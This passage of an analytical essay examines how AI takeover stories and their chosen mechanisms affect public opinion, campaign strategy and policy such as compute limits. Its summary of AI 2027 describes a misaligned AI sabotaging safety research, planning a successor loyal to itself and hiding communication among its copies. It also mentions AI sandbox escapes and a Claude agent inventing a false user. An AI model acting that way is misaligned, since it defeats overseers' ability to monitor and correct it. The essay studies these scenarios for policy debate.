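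Few of these researchers measured action. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to compare possible reasons to act. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read or talk about the risks in the next six months, and found small increases after both the fearful and the hopeful article. Social Change Lab offered its participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it. That total doesn't show how many would have signed after reading about extinction alone. Measuring attitudes may be a poor substitute for measuring action. In two large experiments on other topics, conversations with AI models changed people's attitudes and got them to sign petitions, but the researchers saw no evidence that the two effects were related.

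### No test has varied the mechanism alone

All these tests compared themes, arguments, tones or whole events. No test gave two groups the same story with a different takeover mechanism, so they can't show whether a story about rented servers is more persuasive than one about molecular machines.

| Test | What people saw | What the researchers measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages on six themes | Which messages people found most and least compelling | The other messages |
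| Engagious | Two versions of a script | Reactions and policy support | The earlier round |
| AI Impacts | One of eleven arguments | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Earlier answers and a control argument |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Estimated risk, confidence and priority | Earlier answers |
| Johanna | A fearful, hopeful or mixed article | Perceived risk, policy support and intentions | A control group |
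| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts about the dangers of AI | Views on five topics | Earlier answers |

AI Impacts came closest, because the harm came from human processes in some of its arguments and from hostile AI in others. But these are different threat models, and the arguments also differed in wording and logic. Trippenbach and colleagues tested weapons of mass destruction separately from existential risk, and the weapons did better. That could be because people respond to a concrete means of harm, worry about war, or already know what such weapons do.

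A cleaner test would use one story, with the same AI, ending and stated probability, and vary only how the AI wins. One group would read that it uses a pathogen, another that it hires people and rents servers, and a third that the economy comes to depend on it. A fourth would read only that it wins. Researchers would ask all four groups how likely they thought a takeover was, how worried they felt and which laws they supported, and would offer them a real petition to sign. Some groups should also hear an opponent's reply.

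### Whether the opening hides the real concern

Parts of this strategy are open to Bensinger's charge of manipulation. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners and policymakers should first engage the public on nearby harms, then turn that engagement into rules that also cover existential risks. Nothing in the plan requires anyone to tell the public about the second step. In the essay, the founder writes that useful allies need not be "epistemically aligned", meaning that they need not share the campaigners' beliefs. The example given is opponents of data centres, who are mostly protesting about bills, noise and spoiled landscapes.

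Defenders can reply that these harms are real and deserve laws of their own. The founder considers safer products for children worth winning even if no broader regulation follows. He or she also expects parents who learn about AI companions to begin to see why nobody can make such systems reliably safe. One reader of the essay thought the arguments for extinction risk were wrong and would not join a movement solely about it, but would join one that also addressed visible harms. Such a person could know what the organizers feared and still want the same rules.

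The objection is much stronger when the organizers don't care about the harm they advertise. A group that collects signatures to protect children, and uses them to lobby only on AI takeover, misleads its supporters even if every statement in its leaflet is true. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that opponents may dismiss a campaign as a moral panic, and evidence of an undisclosed purpose would help them do so.

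Engagious' script avoids most of this problem because it goes from jobs to catastrophe in one sitting, so people hear what the campaigners ultimately fear before they judge the policies. The order is still persuasive, but it conceals nothing. This openness may also have little downside, since an experiment with more than 10,000 people found that reading about existential risk did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. But a short advertisement has room for only one of these subjects, and the message tests give campaigners a reason to leave out catastrophe, which worries them most.

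### Which incident comes first

A real incident has an advantage over Sable's story because readers don't have to trust an author's sense of what is plausible. It also shows that at least one step of a takeover is possible. Christiano used the case of the Claude agent's false user this way in his Toronto lectures.

But campaigners still choose which incident to publicize, and they can only choose among events that have happened and that someone noticed. An AI that breaks into another company's systems may leave records and an angry victim. If a government gradually comes to rely on AI for its decisions, there may be no single event to report, and if an AI deceives everyone successfully, there will be nothing to report. A campaign built on incidents will therefore tend to show hacking and escapes more often than economic dependence. This could add to the emphasis that published stories already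 seem to place on sudden attacks.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The same habit means that such a story can get people's attention while giving them a false idea of how often the harm occurs. Attention also follows the news. When the press was full of a scandal about Grok making nude images of people, Social Change Lab's participants wrote much more about child safety.

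Participants in Engagious' August groups linked the Hugging Face incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious thinks this may be because its script mentioned Hollywood. In these films, a machine openly turns on people, but an escape from a sandbox needn't lead to that. The incident made the danger more believable, but it may also have given people a particular picture of how it would unfold.

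Public attention can also widen after a single case. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The coroner cited the negative effects of online content, and the discussion moved from bad posts to how companies design their platforms. In the essay, the founder credits this shift with helping to produce Britain's Online Safety Act. The Act covers far more than the original case, and ministers have since extended it. But the new rules still dealt with harm from online services. Moving public attention from one escaped model to the slow transfer of economic power to AI would be a bigger leap.

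Campaigners could reduce the problem by citing several different kinds of incident and naming the dangers that have not yet caused one. The rule that companies must report incidents would also help, because the public would then see more than the cases that leak. Relying on one example may lead campaigners to a remedy that works less well against other dangers. For example, a kill switch is a natural response to a model that has broken out of its sandbox, but it does much less about the dependence that Sourbut expects to cause trouble first.

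## The charge that takeover stories serve AI companies

A campaigner who publicizes an AI model's escape from its sandbox also tells people how capable the model is. Technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about "rogue" AI agents generate press and impress potential investors. Other critics made similar charges in September and October 2026, after Coxon's resignation and a round of warnings from the heads of AI companies. They said takeover stories advertise the product, present its makers as the only people fit to guard it, and distract from the harm AI already does.

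### The critics' case

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering very large share offerings. He argues that companies that valuable need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Anyone who believes AI could end civilization will also believe it can handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Serazio doesn't deny the danger, but he thinks a true warning can still help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

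Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that both men believe what they say. In his view, conscientious developers treat the danger as the reason to build AI, because they tell themselves that worse people will build it if they don't.

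Seymour also rejects the threat model. He says a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers call a regular pattern in its behaviour a goal, then treat that goal as a cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. If he is right, takeover stories are doubtful no matter who profits from them. But a thermostat turns on the heating without wanting anything, and an AI system that reliably acted to avoid shutdown could be hard to stop even if it had no inner life.

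O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) focuses more on authority. He argues that by warning of a hypothetical catastrophe, the people building AI have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated power. Each company can say that if it slows down, a less careful rival or China will get there first, which makes speed look like the safe choice. He thinks safety teams add moral cover, because routine regulation seems trivial beside work on preventing extinction.

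O'Sullivan's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to fire Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and he soon returned. The episode is good evidence that investors could overrule the people responsible for OpenAI's mission, but much weaker evidence that warnings of extinction had attracted those investors.

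Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She leaves open what the executives believe, but says that whatever their motives, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that people already know about.

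Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the academic version of this charge, based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies promote the idea of artificial general intelligence to raise their own value, and that a developer who warns of losing control of AI is certain to get attention. They advise readers to ask who is speaking and whether that person has a personal, financial or political interest.

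The review by Bareis and colleagues shows a gap in the papers, which came mostly from computer scientists and engineers. A takeover story based on such papers would leave out the owner who bought the chips and decided what to connect the system to. But they did not study what companies publish, so their claim about company motives is an argument rather than a finding. They also acknowledge that critics of the field may publish outside the two databases the review covered.

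### Three claims that need different evidence

The charge combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

- **Companies gain from takeover stories.** To test this, researchers could compare what investors, customers and governments did before and after prominent warnings, if they could separate the warnings from other news.
- **Companies choose takeover mechanisms for that reason.** Internal documents or message tests would be the best evidence. Researchers could also check whether company staff favour mechanisms that flatter the product more often than independent researchers do.
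- **The stories distract the public from present harms.** Experiments can show whether individual readers become less concerned. Counts of news stories, hearings, laws and grants are better evidence of what institutions do.

A company could, for instance, profit from a story that a non-profit wrote in the hope of shutting the company down.

### Whether companies gain

There is little direct evidence that AI companies gain from takeover stories. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026, whereas a successful sales pitch should have raised them. But share prices move for many reasons, and the executives were also proposing to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, and their private backers may have reacted differently.

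*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests the critics may have reversed cause and effect. ChatGPT attracted interest and money to AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. O'Sullivan believes the prospect of building humanity's last invention explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI. He also notes that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in many of its products, which is an ordinary business reason to invest.

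Companies' paid advertisements are very different from the warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If warnings of extinction help sell AI, they probably help sell it to investors and governments, not to households. Serazio could reply that the warnings establish the product's power while the commercials make that power seem friendly, but he would need evidence that buyers connect the two.

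O'Sullivan says the companies' role as guardians requires minimal regulation, yet some of the policies that critics blame on existential risk would have burdened the largest developers. He criticizes President Biden's executive order on AI for placing its strictest duties on the most powerful models, whose makers had to share technical information with the government. Bareis and colleagues cite SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which they say would have brought mandatory safety testing and legal liability. Big companies sometimes benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. To establish that the largest developers stood to gain from these policies, critics would have to show that this advantage was worth more than the cost of complying.

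### Whether companies choose the mechanism

Company insiders have described few takeover mechanisms. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity. Hubinger pointed to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That could explain how an AI becomes powerful, but not what it would do with the power. The news summary of Amodei's January essay also named no means of takeover. These insiders mostly publicized an outcome, sometimes with a probability.

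A vague warning about AI takeover is poor evidence of a commercial motive. AI companies might benefit from leaving out how a takeover would happen, because buyers who read about an AI stealing customers' passwords learn of a particular defect, while unspecified power sounds impressive. But the independent scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction also left out the mechanism, so that people who disagreed about it could sign together.

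Marx's example fits the charge better, because an AI that escapes has shown skill and independence. A company that chose mechanisms to promote its product would probably talk a lot about escapes and hacking and much less about economic dependence, since it wants customers to depend on AI. Researchers could test this by comparing how often each mechanism appears in company statements and in independent work. They would have to account for other reasons escapes get publicized, since escapes leave records and make better stories.

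A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on companies' commercial interests, is that takeover stories are easy to tell. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories, which make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say they chose Sable's story partly because it was easy to write.

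Many of the people who tell takeover stories want to stop the companies. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign against building superintelligence, and a ban would end the business that the stories supposedly promote. These groups have their own interests, since they need donors, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. O'Sullivan says that money from effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, helped takeover ideas spread through universities and governments. The companies may have found the stories useful, but O'Sullivan traces the story of superintelligence back to the Cold War strategy and computing theory of the 1950s, decades before anyone founded OpenAI or Anthropic.

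Company leaders have also taken a legal risk. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. The following week, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow progress, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had foreseen the legal risk, and his essay asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety, though Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

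Amodei's willingness to run that risk makes a pure marketing stunt less likely, but it doesn't settle whether takeover stories serve AI companies. The plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown would hurt customers by weakening competition, and that rivals who all slow down together could save money. Critics accuse AI executives of using the threat of extinction to sell AI, but the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, uses it against those executives, warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

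*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that agreements at OpenAI seem to have restricted discussion of all kinds of harm. If OpenAI had seen talk of extinction as free advertising, it would have had a reason to exempt such talk from the agreements.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

The claim about distraction is several years old. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published the next year, defended taking the larger danger seriously. Neither side had tested how warnings affect readers.

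For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Everyone came from Prolific, an online service that recruits research participants, and nobody took part twice.

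Each experiment had four groups. The first saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second saw five about immediate risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

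Participants then rated existential catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits from AI on up to three measures: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment used all three.

The headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right about distraction, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effects on those ratings, compared with the control group. The p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses.

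| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
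| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only rating that fell was for the impact of immediate harms, in the second experiment. People who had read about existential risk rated that impact lower, but the difference just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this difference. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

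These results count strongly against a large effect on individual readers, but they leave room for a small one. People saw five headlines once, while public debate can go on for months. They also rated each danger separately, so they could score all of them highly without choosing between them. The control group read nothing, so if the headlines made people more worried about AI in general, that could have hidden some distraction from present problems. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

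### How institutions divide their attention

Takeover stories could shift coverage and laws away from present harms even if every reader stayed just as concerned about those harms, because newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time. An editor who leads with extinction has to move another story down, and a legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on workplace surveillance. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and agenda-setting.

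Bareis and colleagues argue that public and political attention is limited, so attention to one possible future must come from something else. But it need not come from the present harms of AI. An editor might drop a sports story to make room for one about takeover, and politicians who start reading about takeover might go on to ask about bias or surveillance.

The record so far is mixed. O'Sullivan notes that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, concentrated on extreme risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. The organizers said existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. In the United States, though, Biden's executive order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, and O'Sullivan acknowledges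 that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

Funders also kept supporting work on present harms after the 2023 warnings. In August that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Three years later, Lennard herself describes growing opposition to data centres and AI in schools, so the public had clearly not forgotten present harms. She could answer that opposition would have grown faster without the warnings. To test that, researchers would have to compare newspapers or legislatures that discussed extinction with similar ones that did not.

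### Selling reassurance

People who play down the danger also choose what to publicize. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Model Republic, 2026), Philip Dowdell found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to link to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. Some defended the sale of advanced chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Dowdell traced at least two dozen AI campaigns to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm.

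Most of the posts did not disclose payment. One that did named Build American AI, a political group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, people linked to the group encouraged influencers to promote American AI and to discuss how Chinese progress could endanger American jobs, data privacy and national security. Critics of American companies also worry about jobs and privacy, but this campaign used those worries as reasons to support the companies against a foreign rival.

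Dowdell inferred the payments mainly from tracking links that the posts shared, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic also has a side in this dispute because it belongs to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The investigation doesn't establish who paid for the attacks on "doomers", and some of the campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Still, the tracking links and sponsorship labels are more direct evidence of payment for particular messages than critics have offered for takeover stories.

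If industry groups did fund the attacks, takeover stories can't always be good for business. The same company might welcome talk of enormous power when raising money and prefer reassurance when a legislature is considering a law. An interest in the outcome doesn't make either message false, but readers need to know about it. Anyone who reads Amodei's warnings can find out that he runs an AI company, but people who follow an influencer on X may not know that a marketing firm is paying for each click.

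## Whether the choice of mechanism changes the policy conclusion

Companies, campaigners and their critics all have policies to promote, and a takeover story can make one policy look like the obvious answer. Which policy it favors usually depends more on when people could still have prevented the disaster than on the weapon used at the end. If Yudkowsky and Soares had given their fictional AI, Sable, drones instead of a pandemic, a reader who thought someone should have stopped its sixteen-hour training run would think so just as strongly. The weapon matters more to a government that expects to act late, since a stockpile of vaccines wouldn't help against drones.

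### From a turning point to a remedy

| Turning point | Remedy it favours | What has to be true for the remedy to work |
|---|---|---|
| One huge training run produces a dangerous system | Limits on computing power | Dangerous systems need far more computing power than others |
| Developers race each other and skip precautions | A treaty or a pause | Each side can check that the others comply |
| An AI escapes from its developer | Monitoring and incident reports | Attempts leave traces that people can read in time |
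| People hand over decisions bit by bit | Rules on where AI may replace human decisions | Officials can tell real human control from a rubber stamp |

Anyone who pictures a single enormous training run will be drawn to compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and computing power used to train and run it. Only a few manufacturers make advanced chips, and a building that holds tens of thousands of them uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors can track both the chips and the power use.

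If a race between developers makes takeover more likely, the remedy has to bind several of them at once. A company that slows down alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, so it needs to know that the others will slow down too.

In a story about a model escaping, limits on training come too late because the dangerous model already exists. The developer needs to catch the escape attempt, and other companies need to hear about it because they may be running similar models.

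None of these measures does much about gradual dependence. Each system may be small, legal and obedient when a ministry starts to rely on it. A government worried about this would have to choose which decisions people must keep making themselves, such as firing a weapon or refusing someone a pension. It would also have to give those people enough time and knowledge to overrule the system.

Many accounts combine several turning points. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues treat a sudden takeover by one system and a gradual handover to many as routes to the same outcome. They also describe an AI that deliberately works its way into power grids so that people can't shut it down without serious harm, which is both a hostile act and a form of dependence. A writer who covers all of this still has to decide how much space to give each part.

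### The fork in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues bring their story to a turning point and let readers choose between two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They said that the story was not a recommendation and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

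The scenario forks in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has 300,000 copies of an AI system called Agent-4 doing its research and is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. The safety team has only hints of this. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4's workings, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes for thoughts about deception keep going off, but they also give false alarms. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

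The policy choice is therefore whether to stop relying on a suspect AI when stopping could cost the United States its lead. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, but development continues. OpenBrain cuts the private channel through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies contradicting one another, and shuts them down. Its next model reasons in English that staff can read, but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the president makes five other American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. Diplomats discuss a treaty with China but don't reach an agreement.

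A reader could take several policies from this one ending, including better monitoring, outside review and something close to nationalization. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that the ending isn't a roadmap and that they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch. But they do say that slowing down is the better choice at the fork, so a reader who finishes the story wishing OpenBrain would slow down has understood them correctly.

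*AI 2027* also reaches its two endings by different methods. The race ending was written first and follows what seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending started from a chosen result, humans staying in control, and follows the path that seemed most likely to lead there. *AI 2027* says this openly, but "predictive accuracy" therefore describes the race better than the slowdown. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on MIRI's website, calls the race the only realistic path in the scenario and says that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, readers who base their policy demands on the slowdown will ask for too little.

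### What the later revisions changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their dates more than once. In July 2025 they pushed back by a year and a half their median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the best engineer's programming work faster and more cheaply. In November they added in a note that, when they published, 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and their medians had been somewhat later. In December they replaced a graph of AI progress because they had made a mistake producing the original curve. Lifland said on episode 50 of the interview podcast AXRP (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was.

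These dates affect which remedies look possible. If the fork comes in 2027, governments have time for little more than emergency measures inside one company, while a few more years would give them time to negotiate.

In July 2026, the group did recommend a policy, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under this policy, also called Plan A, the United States and China negotiate a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The diplomats in the earlier slowdown ending failed to reach this kind of deal. A month later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad later. They argued that slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. Over sixteen months, the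 group had described three quite different responses to the same fear, that AI would improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

### Testing the link between danger and computing power

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 takes 10^27 operations to train. Its successor, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10^27, or 200 times as many as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25. A law that applied above 10^26 operations would cover both OpenBrain models. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that threshold to decide which models companies had to report, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, uses it to define a frontier model.

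In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that weakens this link. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the figure for OpenBrain's model of late 2025. Anthropic seems to have expected larger runs. In 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

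A rough calculation shows what a run of that size requires. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose that it manages 40% of that in practice:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

About 29,000 of these chips could finish the job in 100 days, and 2,900 could finish it in under three years. The leading AI companies own far more than that, and many governments could own that many too.

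A limit on the size of a single run therefore misses capable models that fall below it, and it gets weaker each year as methods improve. If a new method cuts the computing needed for a given ability to a third, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations takes 10^26 and no longer exceeds the limit. Regulators can set a lower limit, as the European Union did with one of its thresholds (10^25), but they will then catch more harmless models and will have to keep lowering it.

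Limits on training also don't cover the computing power used to run a model afterwards. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving as they spend more computing power on a task, even beyond the most they used per task in training. Two companies could train equally large models and get very different abilities from them, depending on how many chips each used to run its model.

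### Whether hidden projects become easier

The day after Kaplan's statement, a LessWrong user called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Plan A lets companies publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors will watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails sooner. Another user concluded that a pause could not last as long as hoped in Plan A.

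A third user, Vladimir_Nesov, thought this went too far. Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more computation. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then would reduce this to about 10^26, so a secret project would still need a large cluster to match it. He is an outsider, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check his guesses.

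Small projects may also benefit less from new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little at small scale and more as training runs grow. His made-up example is a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that big breakthroughs that work with much less than the leading companies' computing power have been rare. Anthropic's announcement doesn't contradict either point, since a run of 10^26 operations is still enormous.

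### Which forms of compute governance survive

Rules based on a company's total computing power hold up better than rules based on a single training run. Much of the computing in AI research goes into experiments, data and running AI assistants rather than the final training run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

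Larsen and Dean (2026), who both worked on *AI 2027*, propose a rule of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to record every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. Governments or the companies themselves could then cap the share of computing that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to about 20% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent a takeover and that governments should use the year to arrange something more durable.

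A cap like this depends on how people classify research, and a company could describe work on more capable models as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly restricting some harmless work is better than letting dangerous work through. In a longer version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, though nobody has yet tested that estimate on a company doing so.

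Another form that survives is a limit on the supply of chips. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the plan preferred a version in which the world builds far fewer data centres and lets algorithms improve, and thought this alone would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A instead holds back algorithms while computing power grows.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the results of training instead of the resources used. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, until they can understand and monitor AI better. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought this better than counting computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing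 power explains much of the recent acceleration. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but note that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Companies could also keep discovering better methods without using them, and those methods might leak or cause a sudden jump in capabilities if the limit ended.

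People who may fear the same takeover can want different laws because they imagine the dangerous AI being developed in different ways. Someone who imagines one giant training run will want to license giant runs, while someone who imagines thousands of AI researchers running experiments will want to limit the experiments.

### A comparison from misuse

A dispute about AI and biological weapons shows what can happen when a danger becomes closely linked to a favoured policy, though the dispute concerns people misusing AI, not AI taking over.

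In 2023 several papers warned that chatbots might help amateurs start a pandemic, and advocates cited them as a reason to restrict open models, which anyone can download. Restricting them makes sense if the warning is right, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied, and users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. That November, LessWrong user 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science?*, which checked the evidence on biological risk that one policy paper had cited. Much of that evidence traced back to a single exercise in which students used chatbots to learn about pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots had made a difference. 1a3orn also noted that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for most of the weak papers, and accused it of supporting research that would reach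 the same conclusion regardless of the facts.

A funder's preferences don't make a finding false, but the missing comparison group was a flaw. Supporters of restrictions could answer that they were mainly worried about future models, and that proof of danger would come too late if a model had already been released. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it isn't evidence that the chatbots of 2023 helped anyone.

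Hong and colleagues published better evidence in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. The AI models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result weakens the claim that the chatbots of 2023 let amateurs do such work, but it doesn't settle what governments should do about open models. Few people in either group completed the whole set, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might benefit more from the same model. Newer models are also much more capable than those of mid-2025. The trial provides little evidence about takeover stories that involve a pathogen, because an AI with money could hire experienced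 laboratory staff.

The choice of remedy also depends on which step of the attack a writer stresses. Restricting models could help if the obstacle is knowledge, but requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders may be more useful if the obstacle is getting the materials.

### A policy that works whatever the mechanism

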